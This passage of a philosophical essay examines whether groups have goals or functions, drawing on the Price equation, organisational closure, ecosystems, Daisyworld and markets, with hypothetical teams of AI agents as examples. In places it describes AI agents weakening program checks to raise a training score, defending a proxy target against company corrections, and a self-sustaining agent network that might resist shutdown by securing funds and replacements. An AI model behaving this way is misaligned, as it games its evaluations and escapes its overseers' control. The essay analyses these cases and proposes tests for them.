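Vampire bats need regular meals of blood, and a bat that has fed will sometimes regurgitate blood for one that has not. *Individuals versus Groups in Evolutionary Biology* (Okasha, 2010) uses this behaviour to introduce the puzzle of altruism. A bat that accepted blood and never gave any would seem to do better than its neighbours, so selection ought to eliminate the givers. One possible answer is that groups with many givers do better than groups with few. In the early 1970s George Price published an equation that separates selection within groups from selection between them.

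Suppose a developer runs two teams of four AI agents. Some agents share useful findings with their teammates, which takes time away from their own work. Team A has three sharers and team B has one. After each round the developer copies the agents according to their results. The number of copies an agent leaves is

w = 1 + 3p − 0.5s,

where p is the fraction of its team that shares, and s is 1 if the agent itself shares and 0 if it does not. The fractions of a copy in the table are averages over many runs.

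| | Team A | Team B | Both teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharers before copying | 3 of 4 (0.75) | 1 of 4 (0.25) | 4 of 8 (0.5) |
| Copies per sharer | 2.75 | 1.25 | 2.375 |
| Copies per non-sharer | 3.25 | 1.75 | 2.125 |
| Total copies | 11.5 | 6.5 | 18 |
| Sharers among the copies | 8.25 (0.717) | 1.25 (0.192) | 9.5 (0.528) |

The proportion of sharers falls within each team, because a non-sharer always leaves half a copy more than a sharer in the same team. But the proportion across both teams rises from 0.5 to 0.528, because the team with more sharers leaves many more copies.

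For teams of equal size, Price's equation is

w̄ Δp = Cov(W, p) + E(W Δp_team).

On the left, w̄ is the average number of copies per agent, here 2.25, and Δp is the change in the overall fraction of sharers. On the right, W is a team's average number of copies per agent, which is 2.875 for team A and 1.625 for team B. The covariance measures the extent to which teams with more sharers also leave more copies. Each team differs from the mean by 0.25 in its fraction of sharers and by 0.625 in its average number of copies, so the covariance is 0.25 × 0.625 = 0.156. Dividing by 2.25 gives a between-team gain of 0.069.

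The last term averages the changes within the teams, each weighted by the team's W. The weighted change is 2.875 × (−0.0326) for team A and 1.625 × (−0.0577) for team B. Both products equal −0.094, and dividing by 2.25 gives a within-team loss of 0.042. Subtracting this loss from the gain leaves 0.028, the rise in the table.

The rise does not last if the copies stay in their parents' teams. The overall fraction of sharers reaches about 0.57 after three rounds and then declines towards zero, because it can never exceed the fraction in team A, which falls every round. Sharing survives only if something regularly renews the difference between teams, for example if the developer keeps forming new teams in which sharers tend to work with other sharers.

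The developer can also change the rule for copying while keeping the agents and their habits the same. If every member of a team leaves the team's average number of copies, nobody gains by not sharing, so the within-team loss disappears and the fraction of sharers rises to 0.569 in one round. If the developer instead gives each team an equal number of places in the next round and lets teammates compete for them, the between-team gain disappears and the fraction falls to 0.455.

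### Whose purpose is it?

Sharing spreads in the original example because it helps teammates. If this continued long enough, a selected-effects theorist could say that sharing has the function of improving the team's work. That function belongs to a habit of individual agents, even though describing it requires mentioning the team.

One can also do the calculation agent by agent, leaving the teams out. Across both teams, sharers leave an average of 2.375 copies and non-sharers leave 2.125, so sharing is an advantage by this method. Sharers do better because they are more likely to have sharing teammates. The two methods agree on every number, so one cannot tell from the arithmetic whether selection acts on teams or on agents.

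A positive between-team term does not show it either. Suppose that fast agents leave two copies and slow agents leave one, whatever team they are in. If team A has three fast agents and team B has one, the between-team term is 0.042, even though teammates have no effect on each other's success. In the sharing case, an agent's success does depend on its teammates. If the developer swaps the non-sharer in team A for one from team B, the newcomer leaves 3.25 copies instead of 1.75.

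The teams do affect which agents spread, but this is not enough to give the teams a purpose of their own. The within-team loss is 60 per cent of the between-team gain, so a good deal of conflict remains. The developer also copies agents, not teams. Team A produces many new agents but no new teams that inherit its way of working. On Millikan's theory, a feature of the whole team, such as its division of labour, could have a function only if it came from a line of similar teams. On Garson's, the team would have to outlast other teams because of that feature. Neither has happened here, so only the agents' habit of sharing has a claim to a function.

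The case for saying that the team has a purpose is much stronger if the developer copies whole teams. The members then succeed or fail together, and features that depend on several of them can spread. One could reasonably treat such a team as an agent whose goal is to do whatever gets it copied more.

Selection at the two levels can also push the same trait in opposite directions. Garson mentions the sexual aggression of water striders, which selection among individuals may favour and selection among groups may oppose. He therefore accepts that one trait can have conflicting functions. In a company that promotes its best agents and closes its worst teams, hoarding information could help an agent get promoted while making its team more likely to be closed.

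### Separate training, team scores and users' choices

In reinforcement learning, a language model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This resembles Garson's animal with the lever. Developers do not usually train models by copying some agents and discarding others, but the possible attempts do compete for a common resource of a sort. Their probabilities add up to one, so any attempt that becomes more likely takes probability from the rest. If this kind of training can give a tendency a function, it matters a great deal whose success the score measures.

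A developer may *train each agent separately*, rewarding the coder when its own code works and the tester when it finds faults. Each agent then has the tendencies that raised its own score. If the agents later work together and hold their merge count near fifty, no history of selection explains that, because nothing ever rewarded it. The same is true of the shift in users' views caused by the moderation bots that Hammond and colleagues imagined, if each bot was built only to raise engagement or filter posts. That shift would not be a selected effect, but it would be just as real and just as hard to stop.

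The developer might instead *train the whole team on one team score*, such as the number of bugs that stay fixed for a month. Every agent receives the same reward, so none can gain at another's expense, and training favours whatever the agents do that helps the joint result. This is the closest that ordinary training comes to Okasha's unity of purpose. It is still an imperfect way to produce good members, because a shared score does not show which agents earned it. When the developer in the earlier example copies whole teams, team A's one non-sharer is copied too. However many rounds follow, the overall fraction of sharers can approach but never exceed three quarters unless some agent changes its habits.

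Training on a team score also does not guarantee that the team will have the purpose the developer intended. Suppose the score counts the checks that a program passes, and the team discovers that it can raise the score by making the checks easier. Training will then strengthen that habit. According to the selected-effects theory, the habit's function is to raise the score by weakening the checks, because that effect explains why the team still has the habit. The developer wanted better software, which explains why the training took place but not why the habit persisted.

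A third kind of selection begins after training, when users keep some configurations (particular choices of agents, instructions and tools) and drop others. A company might offer thirty configurations and withdraw those that lose their users. This is retention in Garson's sense because nobody has to copy anything, and the configurations compete for the same users. People also keep or drop a team as a whole, which favours agents that work well together.

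But users may keep a configuration for reasons that have little to do with good work. It may report its results with great confidence, or store files in a format that no rival can read. A configuration of the second kind stays in use because it is hard to leave, much as Boorse's small rock stays in place because of what it holds up. On Garson's theory, however, making it hard for users to leave is a selected effect, because that is how the configuration outlasted competitors for the same users. A team could acquire this function even if neither the company nor any of the agents intended it.

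The reason for keeping something can also change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how feathers may have spread first because they attracted mates, then because they kept animals warm, and later because they were good for flying. Godfrey-Smith therefore bases a trait's function on recent selection. Users who first chose a configuration for its speed may now keep it only because all their files are in it. The company could test this by offering some of them an easy way to move their files and seeing how many leave.

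### What selection favoured and what the team pursues

Wright used freshwater plankton to show that the goal of a behaviour can differ from its function. The plankton swim up and down each day as the light changes, and experiments with artificial light indicate that they are keeping the light around them roughly constant. Wright thought the function of this was to secure a steady supply of oxygen, but Okasha says selection more likely favoured it because it helps them avoid predators. Following the light has usually kept them out of danger, but if an experimenter moves the lamp, they will follow the light even when this does nothing to protect them.

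Training can produce the same separation. Suppose a developer trains the coding team on how satisfied its users are, and during training users happen to be happiest in weeks with about fifty merges. The team may learn to keep the count near fifty. Selection favoured that habit because it satisfied users, but the team now pursues fifty merges. As long as the two go together, nobody can tell which one the team is pursuing. If users come to prefer a few large updates, the team may keep producing fifty small ones, and may find ways around any single measure the company takes to reduce them.

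A system can also have a history of selection without the ability to correct for disturbances, or the reverse. A developer might test hundreds of teams in which each agent passes its work to the next, and keep the best. That team has a history of selection, but if one agent fails, the whole line may stop because nothing in the team makes up for the loss. A team that somebody put together yesterday has no such history, but it might keep its merge count steady despite every disturbance.

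Okasha, writing about evolution, notes that a worker honeybee that eats another worker's egg does not really want the queen's offspring to survive. Biologists who say that it does are using a metaphor for the function of its behaviour. Saying that a team of AI agents "wants" a high score because its developer used that score to train it is a similar metaphor, until someone shows that the team now adjusts its behaviour to get a high score.

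García-Valdecasas and Deacon object more generally to defining functions by history. They argue that natural selection is a passive filter, and that organisms have to do the work of staying alive before there is anything to filter. They conclude that a trait's function should depend on the work it does now. Defenders of selected effects can answer that they are explaining why a trait is common, not how it works. But the objection is a good reason not to infer a team's present goal from its training score alone.

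The training score is still a good source of hypotheses, and a developer can test them by changing the training. Biologists usually cannot run this kind of test, because they cannot rerun the evolution of zebras without flies. The developer of the coding team can train a second set of teams on tasks where the number of merges is unrelated to user satisfaction, and then disturb both sets. If only the original teams return to fifty merges, the link between merges and satisfaction during training explains how they acquired that goal.

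## Self-maintenance and the case of ecosystems

William Harvey showed in 1628 that the heart circulates the blood, more than two centuries before Darwin explained how hearts could have evolved. He did this by studying how bodies operate, so perhaps a part's function depends on what it does now and not on its past. This would make it easier to assign functions to the parts of ecosystems, which do not reproduce as animals do, and of new groups of AI agents, which have hardly any history. Philosophers have developed the idea in two ways, making functions depend either on what an observer wants to explain or on how a system keeps itself going.

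### Functions that depend on the question

A function in Cummins's sense is a contribution to some capacity of a larger system, also called a *causal role*. One of his examples is an assembly line, where we explain how the line can produce a car by dividing the job into simpler tasks and saying which worker or machine does each. A worker can do many things, but the worker's function on the line is the one that appears in the explanation. If the line makes two products, the same worker may have a function in making one and none in making the other.

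The observer chooses which capacity to explain. The tester's function in the coding team is to catch faults if a manager is explaining how the team produces reliable software, but to use computing time if an accountant is explaining how it runs up such a large bill. Both statements can be true, and neither implies that the team is trying to write good software or to spend money. On Cummins's account, even an organism has a function only as part of something larger, such as a hive.

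Functions are therefore easy to assign. The heart makes the noise of the circulation throb, so producing a throbbing noise might seem to be one of its functions. Cummins replied that such an analysis is hardly worth giving. An analysis explains more when the parts' abilities are much simpler than the whole's and different in kind, and when much depends on how the parts fit together. The noise of the circulation is little more than the sum of its parts' noises. These criteria are a sensible guide to which explanations are interesting, but they do not separate help from harm, since a tumour that grows its own blood supply contributes in an intricate way to the body's capacity to die of cancer.

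### Parts that keep one another going

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, looked for a less arbitrary standard in the way living things maintain themselves. A candle flame is a simple example of self-maintenance. Its heat vaporises wax, keeps the temperature high enough for burning, and sets up a current that draws in oxygen and carries away waste gases. The flame and these conditions depend on each other, and Mossio and colleagues call this kind of mutual dependence *organisational closure*.

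On their account, a part has a function if it meets three conditions:

1. The part helps to maintain the organisation of the system.
2. That organisation helps to produce and maintain the part.
3. The system is *differentiated*, meaning that it produces distinct parts that help to maintain it in different ways.

A heart qualifies because it keeps the body supplied with blood, and the body grows and feeds the heart. Nothing in a candle flame qualifies, because its many kinds of molecule all contribute to the same pattern. A cell, by contrast, makes parts that do different things. Its membrane keeps its chemicals at the right concentrations, and its DNA serves as a template for replacing proteins as they break down.

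A part can have a function even if the organism can survive without it. An animal that loses an eye may survive by relying more on its hearing. Mossio and colleagues would say that the animal has shifted to a different "regime of self-maintenance". The eye had a function because the earlier regime depended on it.

They also use closure to identify the goals of the whole system, which are the states in which it can go on existing. A closed system has to behave in certain ways or it will disappear, so its behaviour makes a difference to the system itself, regardless of what interests an observer. Carrying people makes no such difference to a car, because it does nothing to build or repair the car's pistons.

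A stake of this kind may not amount to a goal. A flame needs wax but does nothing to find more when it runs low, while a hungry fox goes hunting. We can learn from closure what a system needs to continue, but to learn whether it pursues its continuation, we have to see how it responds when something threatens it. Some animals, such as salmon that die after spawning, also pursue ends that kill them.

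### Does history come back in?

Reproduction is also a problem for the account of functions. Artiga and Martínez, in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, point out that a donkey's sperm does nothing to keep the donkey alive. Greylag geese make calls that stop their young from trying to fly too early, but the calls do nothing for the parent. Both the sperm and the calls obviously have functions, yet neither seems to meet the first condition.

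Defenders of the organisational account had already suggested that a parent and its offspring together form an "encompassing system", which outlasts either animal and which the sperm helps to maintain. Artiga and Martínez argue that this turns the account into the kind of explanation that Millikan and Neander give. The larger system is a lineage, and this donkey has sperm because sperm helped its ancestors to reproduce. Hearts have also kept the lineage going, so there seems to be no principled reason to treat them differently. The organisational account would then lose its main attraction, which was that it connected a part's function with what the part does now.

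Mossio and Saborido (2016), in *Functions, organization and etiology*, reply that closure is a pattern of dependence, not a series of past events. The heart maintains the lungs, which then maintain the heart, and so on. Strictly speaking, this is a chain that runs forward in time, and it becomes a circle only when we treat the earlier and later heart as the same heart and ignore the order of events. We can do the same with parents and offspring, because the same pattern of dependence recurs in each generation. An observer needs time to detect the pattern, but a part can have a function without having performed it for any length of time, and could even perform it only once in the history of life.

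The reply has the odd consequence that the sperm of many generations must count as one trait, because no single donkey's sperm helps to maintain itself. Mossio and Saborido accept this for the purpose of assigning functions. The reply is more natural for hearts, where closure does differ from selected effects because it requires no ancestors or rivals. Millikan's accidental double of a living person has a heart with a function from the start, since the heart and the rest of the body keep each other going. On this account, two coding teams that work identically in identical surroundings also have the same functions, even if a company selected one from hundreds and wrote the other at the first attempt.

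### A bromeliad and its spiders

In 2014 Nei Nunes-Neto, Alvaro Moreno and Charbel El-Hani extended the organisational account to ecosystems. Their example was a bromeliad, a plant whose leaves form a rosette, and the spiders, flies and other organisms that live on or around it. The spiders eat insects, and their droppings and leftovers can feed the plant. In a greenhouse experiment on one species, *Bromelia balansae*, jumping spiders contributed 18% of the plant's nitrogen. In a one-year field study of the same species, plants with spiders grew leaves 15% longer than plants from which researchers had excluded spiders.

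Finding the functions here means looking for *constraints*, which channel a flow of matter or energy without being used up by it, as blood vessels channel oxygen. The plant channels carbon from the air into its leaves and gives the spider a place to live and hunt. The spider brings the rosette nitrogen from insects that would otherwise have flown away. Bacteria and fungi turn the spider's waste into nutrients that the plant can absorb. A set of constraints is closed if each one depends on at least one of the others and also supports at least one of them. The plant, the spider and the decomposers all meet this condition, so each has a function in this small ecosystem. Rain also helps, but nothing on the plant produces it, so it has no function there.

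Even fire can have a function if the ecosystem controls it. In some Eurasian forests, the pines shed their dead lower branches, so fires usually stay near the ground. These low fires probably kill young spruces, which would otherwise help flames reach the treetops. The fires help keep the forest suitable for pines, which in turn tend to keep the fires low.

None of this shows that the bromeliad and its residents have a common goal. The plants without spiders grew less, as one would expect of anything that loses part of its food supply. The case for a goal would be stronger if, after losing their spiders, the plants attracted other insect-eaters and their nitrogen supply recovered.

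### Where does an ecosystem end?

A bromeliad is unusually easy to tell apart from its surroundings. Christopher Lean, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, argues that closure is rare in larger ecosystems because populations keep moving in and out and the local mix of species keeps changing. Defenders of closure answer that species brought together by chance can still come to depend on one another, and that only some of the influences on a system have to form a circle. Many ecosystems then count as having closure, but closure becomes less informative, because a pond may contain one circle of dependence while the valley around it contains another that includes the pond.

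In *Functions in Ecosystem Ecology*, Odenbaugh (2019) prefers to define functions by causal role, which doesn't require the ecosystem to maintain the part that has the function. An ecologist who wants to know how a forest gets usable nitrogen can say that bacteria in the roots of certain plants have the function of supplying it. In *Why the Liberality Criterion Is Dysfunctional for Theories of Ecological Function*, Clark (2025) notes that Odenbaugh extends such functions to lightning and volcanoes. Forests don't maintain volcanoes, but both lightning and volcanoes help to convert nitrogen from the air.

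Defining functions as causal roles may count too many effects as functions, even for ecologists. When sea otters became scarce on parts of the west coast of North America, the urchins they ate multiplied and destroyed the kelp forests. Ecologists say that eating urchins is a function of otters, but not that eliminating urchins is one, although both can appear in explanations. Morrow suggests in *A Causal-Role Account of Ecological Role Functions* that a function is an activity that would continue under many different ecological conditions. Deer browse wherever they live, but they overbrowse only where there are too many of them. Deer in a forest ruined by overbrowsing have not malfunctioned, because each is browsing as deer always do.

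Dussault and Bouchard argue that a species has a function in an ecosystem if it makes the ecosystem more likely to last, for example by helping a coral reef absorb shocks and remain a coral reef. They think this account suits ecology better than Garson's broad version of selected effects. Ecologists who call a species a pollinator usually want to explain how pollination happens reliably, not why that species lives there. On Dussault and Bouchard's account, a function can also depend on what a species would do under future conditions. A plant that contributes little in ordinary years can have a function because it would hold the soil together after a fire.

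Clark objects to the way philosophers choose between these theories, which is to reject any that admits too many or too few functions. Suppose that species A, B and C form an ecosystem on one island, and that species T sometimes arrives from another island. After a storm, T brings seeds that help the island recover, but A, B and C crowd T out once they have recovered. Does T have a function in their ecosystem?

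A selected-effects theorist will probably deny that T has a function if T did not evolve alongside the others. For a causal-role theorist, the answer depends on whether we are explaining how the island recovers or how its residents keep newcomers out. The organisational account has trouble with T's home population, which keeps sending migrants and gets nothing back. If that population has no function, the account leaves out something the island depends on, but if it has one, the island's organisation is not really closed. On the persistence account, T matters a little in quiet years and a lot after a storm. But if T replaces B and the ecosystem carries on, it is unclear what the account implies about B's former function.

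Clark concludes that each theory explains something useful about the islands but none can draw a sharp line, because ecosystems have no sharp edges, and that we should therefore judge a theory by how well it helps us understand the case. This is good advice for ecologists assigning functions, but someone deciding whether to shut down a group of AI agents needs more, because a claim about the group's goal has to be falsifiable. An investigator may choose where to draw the boundary, but should not choose the result of the test. For example, the investigator's preferred theory does not affect whether the island's plants grow back after a storm when someone keeps T away.

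### Daisyworld

The largest ecosystem is the biosphere. In the 1970s the chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis developed the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that living things help keep the Earth fit for life. Critics objected that organisms would need foresight to do this. In 1983 Andrew Watson and Lovelock responded with Daisyworld, a mathematical model of a planet where daisies stabilise the temperature without foresight.

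Daisyworld has black daisies, white daisies and bare ground. The white daisies reflect 75% of the sunlight that hits them, the ground 50% and the black daisies 25%, so black patches are warmer than white ones. Let T be the planet's average temperature in degrees Celsius, and A the fraction of sunlight that the whole planet reflects. In a simple version of the model, the temperature of a patch that reflects a fraction a is

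T_patch = T + 20(A − a).

Both kinds of daisy grow best at 22.5 degrees, and their growth falls off equally on either side:

growth = 1 − 0.003265(22.5 − T_patch)².

New daisies need bare ground, and both kinds die at the same rate. If both are to hold steady, they must therefore grow equally fast, which means that the black patches must be as far above 22.5 degrees as the white ones are below it. The formula for T_patch makes black patches 20 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 10 degrees warmer than white ones. The black patches must then be at 27.5 degrees and the white ones at 17.5. Putting the black patches' values into the formula gives

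T = 32.5 − 20A.

A brighter sun favours white daisies, and more white daisies make A larger. While both kinds survive, the planet therefore gets slightly cooler as its sun gets brighter. The table uses Watson and Lovelock's values for sunlight and for the daisies' death rate.

| Brightness of the sun | Black daisies | White daisies | Temperature with daisies | Temperature without daisies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
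| 0.8 | 55% | 12% | 24.6 °C | 10.6 °C |
| 1.0 | 27% | 40% | 21.8 °C | 26.9 °C |
| 1.2 | 10% | 58% | 20.1 °C | 40.9 °C |

Nothing on Daisyworld represents a target for the planet. Each daisy has a temperature at which it grows best, but the planet does not settle at that temperature, and no daisy responds to the planet's average temperature. Still, the average shows persistence. If someone kills half the white daisies, the planet warms, white daisies spread, and the temperature comes back down. Painting every daisy grey would disconnect the mechanism, and the temperature would then follow the sun. By these tests, Daisyworld has a goal in the same modest sense as a thermostat.

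Daisyworld works partly because it conveniently assumes that, when the planet is too hot, the colour that cools a daisy also cools the planet, so a change that helps the daisy helps the planet too. In 1998 Robertson and Robinson let the daisies' preferred temperature evolve. The daisies adapted to whatever climate they found, and the regulation broke down. Daisyworld shows that regulation without foresight is possible, but not whether the Earth's organisms achieve it.

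### Selection with only one biosphere

The molecular biologist W. Ford Doolittle, an early critic of the Gaia hypothesis, argued in 1981 that natural selection could not have made the Earth good at regulating anything, because the Earth has no offspring and no competitors.

Doolittle later looked for ways round this objection, and in 2014 he proposed that survival alone can have some of the same effects as selection. Suppose that life begins on 1,000 planets. On half of them it happens to stabilise the climate, and each of these planets has a 90% chance of keeping its life through each period. The others have a 50% chance. After five periods, about 295 of the stable planets and 16 of the others still have life, so 95% of the survivors have stabilising life although no planet has reproduced. The survivors have also had more time to acquire further stabilising features.

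This explains why stabilising features would be common among old biospheres, but not how any planet first acquired them. It also explains little about the Earth in particular, since we could not have found ourselves on a planet whose life had died out. On Garson's amended definition, the features would not have functions, because distant planets do not draw on a common resource. Dussault and Bouchard similarly suggest that selection by persistence among ecosystems may not meet Garson's conditions.

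In 2017 Doolittle suggested looking at processes such as the nitrogen cycle instead of whole planets. The bacteria that carry out one step of the cycle may die out, but the previous step still produces a compound that other bacteria can live on, so others eventually take over the missing step. In Doolittle's phrase, selection favours the song and not the singers. He acknowledged that this stretches the usual idea of natural selection, since the cycle persists without having offspring. Some human institutions fit this picture too. For example, a company's procedure for reviewing code may outlast every person and AI model that has carried it out.

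### What closure would require of a network of AI agents

Mossio and Saborido allow that social and ecological systems might be closed organisations. *Function and normativity in social-ecological systems* (Nunes-Neto, Saborido and colleagues, 2016) discusses functions in farms, fisheries and cities, which are mixed systems of people and other living things. A network of AI agents could also be closed, but its members would have to do much more than exchange messages.

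The coding team falls well short. The company pays for the computers, chooses the models and replaces agents that fail. However well the planner and the reviewer support each other's work, both stop when the company stops paying. To become closed, a network would have to secure at least the following for itself:

- *Computing power.* The network would have to rent or own machines, move its members when a machine fails, and keep copies of their instructions and records.
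- *Funds.* Some members would have to earn money, and the network would have to control how it is spent.
- *Replacement members.* When an agent breaks down or a supplier withdraws a model, the network would have to start a new agent and give it whatever it needs to take over the job.

These activities would also have to support one another. Coders might earn money that a treasurer uses to rent the machines they all run on. A recruiter might replace any member that fails, and another member could replace the recruiter. Each role would then have a function according to the organisational account. A computer worm that only copies itself from machine to machine is more like the candle flame, because every copy does the same thing.

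The network would not have to be self-sufficient. Animals do not make their own oxygen, and a closed network could buy electricity and chips from others. Replacing members is a harder case, because the network would probably start another copy of a model that some company had trained, whereas a body grows its own heart. But the organisational account requires only that the system have some control over how its parts come to exist and keep going. Choosing a model, instructing it and paying for its computing time may be enough.

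The choice of boundary also matters. Suppose the coding team's software earns the company's income, and the company's staff use that income to pay for the team's computers. This forms a circle that runs through the company, so the agents have functions in keeping the company going, and closure gives no reason to say that the team has a stake of its own. That could change gradually if the staff handed over billing to the agents one year, purchasing the next, and later the choice of new agents. At some point the whole circle would lie inside the team, even if nobody had decided to make the team independent.

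A group of agents can be hard to control long before that. The coding team, for example, could defend its fifty merges a day while running on computers that the company pays for. A closed network, however, might do nothing to defend itself. An investigator could test this by running a copy in a sealed simulation, cancelling its largest contract and withdrawing the model that most of its members use. If the network keeps working as before until its money runs out, it is like the flame that burns until its wax is gone. If it finds new customers, moves to cheaper machines and retrains its members' replacements on a different model, it is pursuing its own survival, and cutting off its funds may not be enough to stop it.

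## Do markets have goals?

People attribute goals to markets when they say that the market wants lower interest rates or growth. A market has many members that respond to one another, it often recovers from disturbances, and usually nobody is in charge of it. A market is therefore a promising candidate for a familiar group that has a goal its members lack.

### Organisations and spontaneous orders

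The economist Friedrich Hayek denied that markets have goals. His *Kinds of Order in Society* (1964, reprinted in 1981) distinguishes two ways in which the activities of many people can fit together. In an *organisation*, such as a company or an army, someone decides what the whole should achieve and assigns the tasks. A *spontaneous order* forms without a plan, because each member responds to its own circumstances in a regular way. Hayek compared it to a crystal, which a chemist can grow by creating the right conditions but cannot build by putting each molecule in its place.

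Hayek thought that markets, like languages, were spontaneous orders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* quotes the example of tin. If one source of tin dries up, the price rises and manufacturers far away use less of it, without needing to know what happened or to be told to save tin.

Hayek wrote in 1976 that a household or a firm divides its means among its ends according to a single plan, but "the market order serves no such single order of ends". In the same passage, reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017), he describes a national economy as many separate economies that trade with one another. He had already complained in *The Confusion of Language in Political Thought* (1968) that much of our vocabulary makes social institutions sound like persons.

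This distinction shows that no designer gave a market a purpose, but not that a market lacks a goal of its own. Hayek classed living organisms as spontaneous orders too, and a fox has the goal of getting food although nobody arranged its cells. To find out whether a market has a goal, we have to look at how it responds to disturbances, as we would with a fox.

### A price that returns to thirty

Suppose that when fish costs p pounds a crate, the buyers at a harbour want 100 − 2p crates a day and the fishing crews bring 10 + p. The two amounts match at £30, when 40 crates change hands. At other prices they differ by 90 − 3p, which economists call the *excess demand*. Suppose also that the price moves each day by a tenth of the excess demand:

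next day's price = p + 0.1(90 − 3p) = 9 + 0.7p.

If a rumour pushes the price up to £36, it returns towards £30.

| Day | Price | Crates buyers want | Crates crews bring | Unsold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £36.00 | 28.0 | 46.0 | 18.0 |
| 1 | £34.20 | 31.6 | 44.2 | 12.6 |
| 2 | £32.94 | 34.1 | 42.9 | 8.8 |
| 5 | £31.01 | 38.0 | 41.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | £30.17 | 39.7 | 40.2 | 0.5 |

The gap shrinks by 30% a day, and a price that starts at £20 climbs towards £30 at the same rate, so the price shows both persistence and plasticity. It also meets Nagel's condition, because the authorities could disconnect the mechanism by fixing the price. At a fixed price of £24, buyers would want 52 crates but the crews would bring only 34, and the shortage would last as long as the rule did.

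Still, £30 is not the market's goal. If a storm damages some boats and the crews bring six fewer crates at every price, the price settles at £32 and stays there. The market returns to the point where the crews bring as many crates as buyers want, whatever the price. Growth is not its goal either. If buyers want 15 fewer crates at every price, the price falls to £25 and sales shrink from 40 crates to 35, and nothing in the market pushes them back up. An economy may well tend to grow when it is full of people who want higher incomes, but higher incomes are those people's goal rather than the economy's.

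Even matching supply and demand is a goal only in the modest sense that a thermostat has one. The formula leaves out who changes the price. Kirman (1992) points out in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* that economists have no adequate model of this, because if every trader takes the price as given, nobody is left to adjust it. In a real harbour, a crew with unsold crates cuts its price because fish spoils, and no crew is trying to make total supply match total demand.

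When the authorities fix the price at £24, some of the buyers lucky enough to get fish will resell it on the quay, where 34 crates can fetch £33 each. The market gets round an obstacle, as a system with a goal would, but each reseller only wants to make £9 a crate. Anyone who knows what the traders want and what deals are open to them can predict both the falling price and the reselling without attributing a goal to the market.

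### What a competitive market maximises

Welfare economics offers a stronger case. In a *competitive equilibrium*, all traders take prices as given and buy the best bundle of goods they can afford, and supply matches demand for every good. Takashi Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that under standard assumptions such an equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of the traders' utilities,

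a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ.

The equilibrium of a competitive market maximizes a weighted sum of the traders' utilities, which looks like the objective of a single rational agent. This result mainly assumes that people always want more, that each extra unit of a good never adds more utility than the one before, and that producers do not become more efficient by getting bigger. Each trader's weight is one divided by their marginal utility of income, the utility that one more pound would bring them. An extra pound usually matters less to someone who has many, so the rich usually get larger weights.

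In Negishi's proof, the weights depend on what everybody owned to begin with. For any set of weights, some allocation of goods maximises the weighted sum. That allocation meets every condition for an equilibrium, except that some people may be spending more than they have and others less. Negishi's procedure raises the weights of those who underspend and lowers the weights of those who overspend, and some set of weights makes every budget balance.

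If utilities are concave and *homogeneous* (roughly, doubling everything a person has doubles their utility), the equilibrium maximises a weighted geometric mean of the utilities (see Garg, Tao and Végh 2024). When budgets are fixed, each person's weight is their budget.

Goeree (2022), in *The Economy's Potential*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two traders share three units of each of two goods, which we can call bread and wine. Their utilities are

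u₁ = 2 log(bread) + log(wine)
u₂ = log(bread) + 2 log(wine).

People with utilities of this form, known as Cobb–Douglas, spend a fixed share of their income on each good. The first trader spends two thirds on bread, and the second spends two thirds on wine. In this economy, the weights equal the traders' shares of total wealth.

If the first trader starts with 80% of both goods, the market maximises 0.8u₁ + 0.2u₂. A government could change this sum to 0.5u₁ + 0.5u₂ by transferring enough bread and wine to the second trader to make the two equally rich.

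| | Wealth split 80/20 | Wealth split 50/50 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of bread ÷ price of wine | 1.5 | 1 |
| First trader ends up with | 2.67 bread, 2 wine | 2 bread, 1 wine |
| Second trader ends up with | 0.33 bread, 1 wine | 1 bread, 2 wine |
| 0.8u₁ + 0.2u₂ | 1.90 | 1.39 |
| 0.5u₁ + 0.5u₂ | 0.78 | 1.39 |

The transfer makes the outcome much worse by the first measure, yet nothing in the market works to undo it. The traders exchange bread and wine on the new terms. An agent that had really been trying to maximise the first sum would still prefer the old allocation and would return to it if it could.

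A defender might reply that the market has the more general goal of maximising the sum weighted by wealth, whoever happens to be wealthy. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, describe competitive markets as "computing" such a sum on the principle of one dollar, one vote. They contrast it with a sum that gives equal weight to the smallest improvement each person can notice. Suppose two colleagues want the only parking space beside their building, and one of them uses a wheelchair. Most people would give the space to the wheelchair user, but if their employer auctions it, the richer colleague may get it.

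The general version does hold for any distribution of wealth, but it adds little. An allocation is efficient if nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Under the same assumptions, every efficient allocation maximises the weighted sum for some set of weights and is an equilibrium for some distribution of wealth. So saying that a market maximises a weighted sum amounts to saying that its traders leave no mutually beneficial exchange undone. That could be false, and it is useful to know when it is true, but each trader's wish to do better already explains it.

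### The representative consumer

Economists who model whole countries often treat all consumers as one "representative" consumer with a single utility function. If that worked, we could treat the representative's goal as the market's goal. Kirman argues that this approach can fail badly even when the representative buys exactly what the real consumers buy in total.

In an example Jerison constructed in 1984, two consumers receive fixed shares of total income and face two situations with different prices and incomes. The representative consumer prefers the first situation, but both real consumers prefer the second, so a government that tried to please the representative would choose the situation both real consumers like less. The preferences can differ in this way because economists infer the representative's preferences from total purchases, which don't show who gets what.

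Most markets have no such representative at all. In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu worked out what a market's excess demand must have in common with the excess demand of the individuals in it. If we set aside prices very close to zero, there are only three such properties:

1. It is continuous, so it does not jump when prices change slightly.
2. Its total value across all goods is zero, because people's spending matches their income.
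3. It depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price changes nothing.

Ordinary, consistent consumers can together produce any pattern of excess demand that has these three properties. As a group, they may choose x when they could have had y, and on another occasion choose y when they could have had x, which a textbook consumer never does. The market may also have several equilibria. For example, the excess demand for fish might be zero at £20, £30 and £40, with the price tending to move away from £30 towards £20 or £40. If someone then raises the price from £30 to £31, it keeps rising to £40. The harbour price recovered because the formulas for supply and demand were simple, and the traders' rationality would not have guaranteed it.

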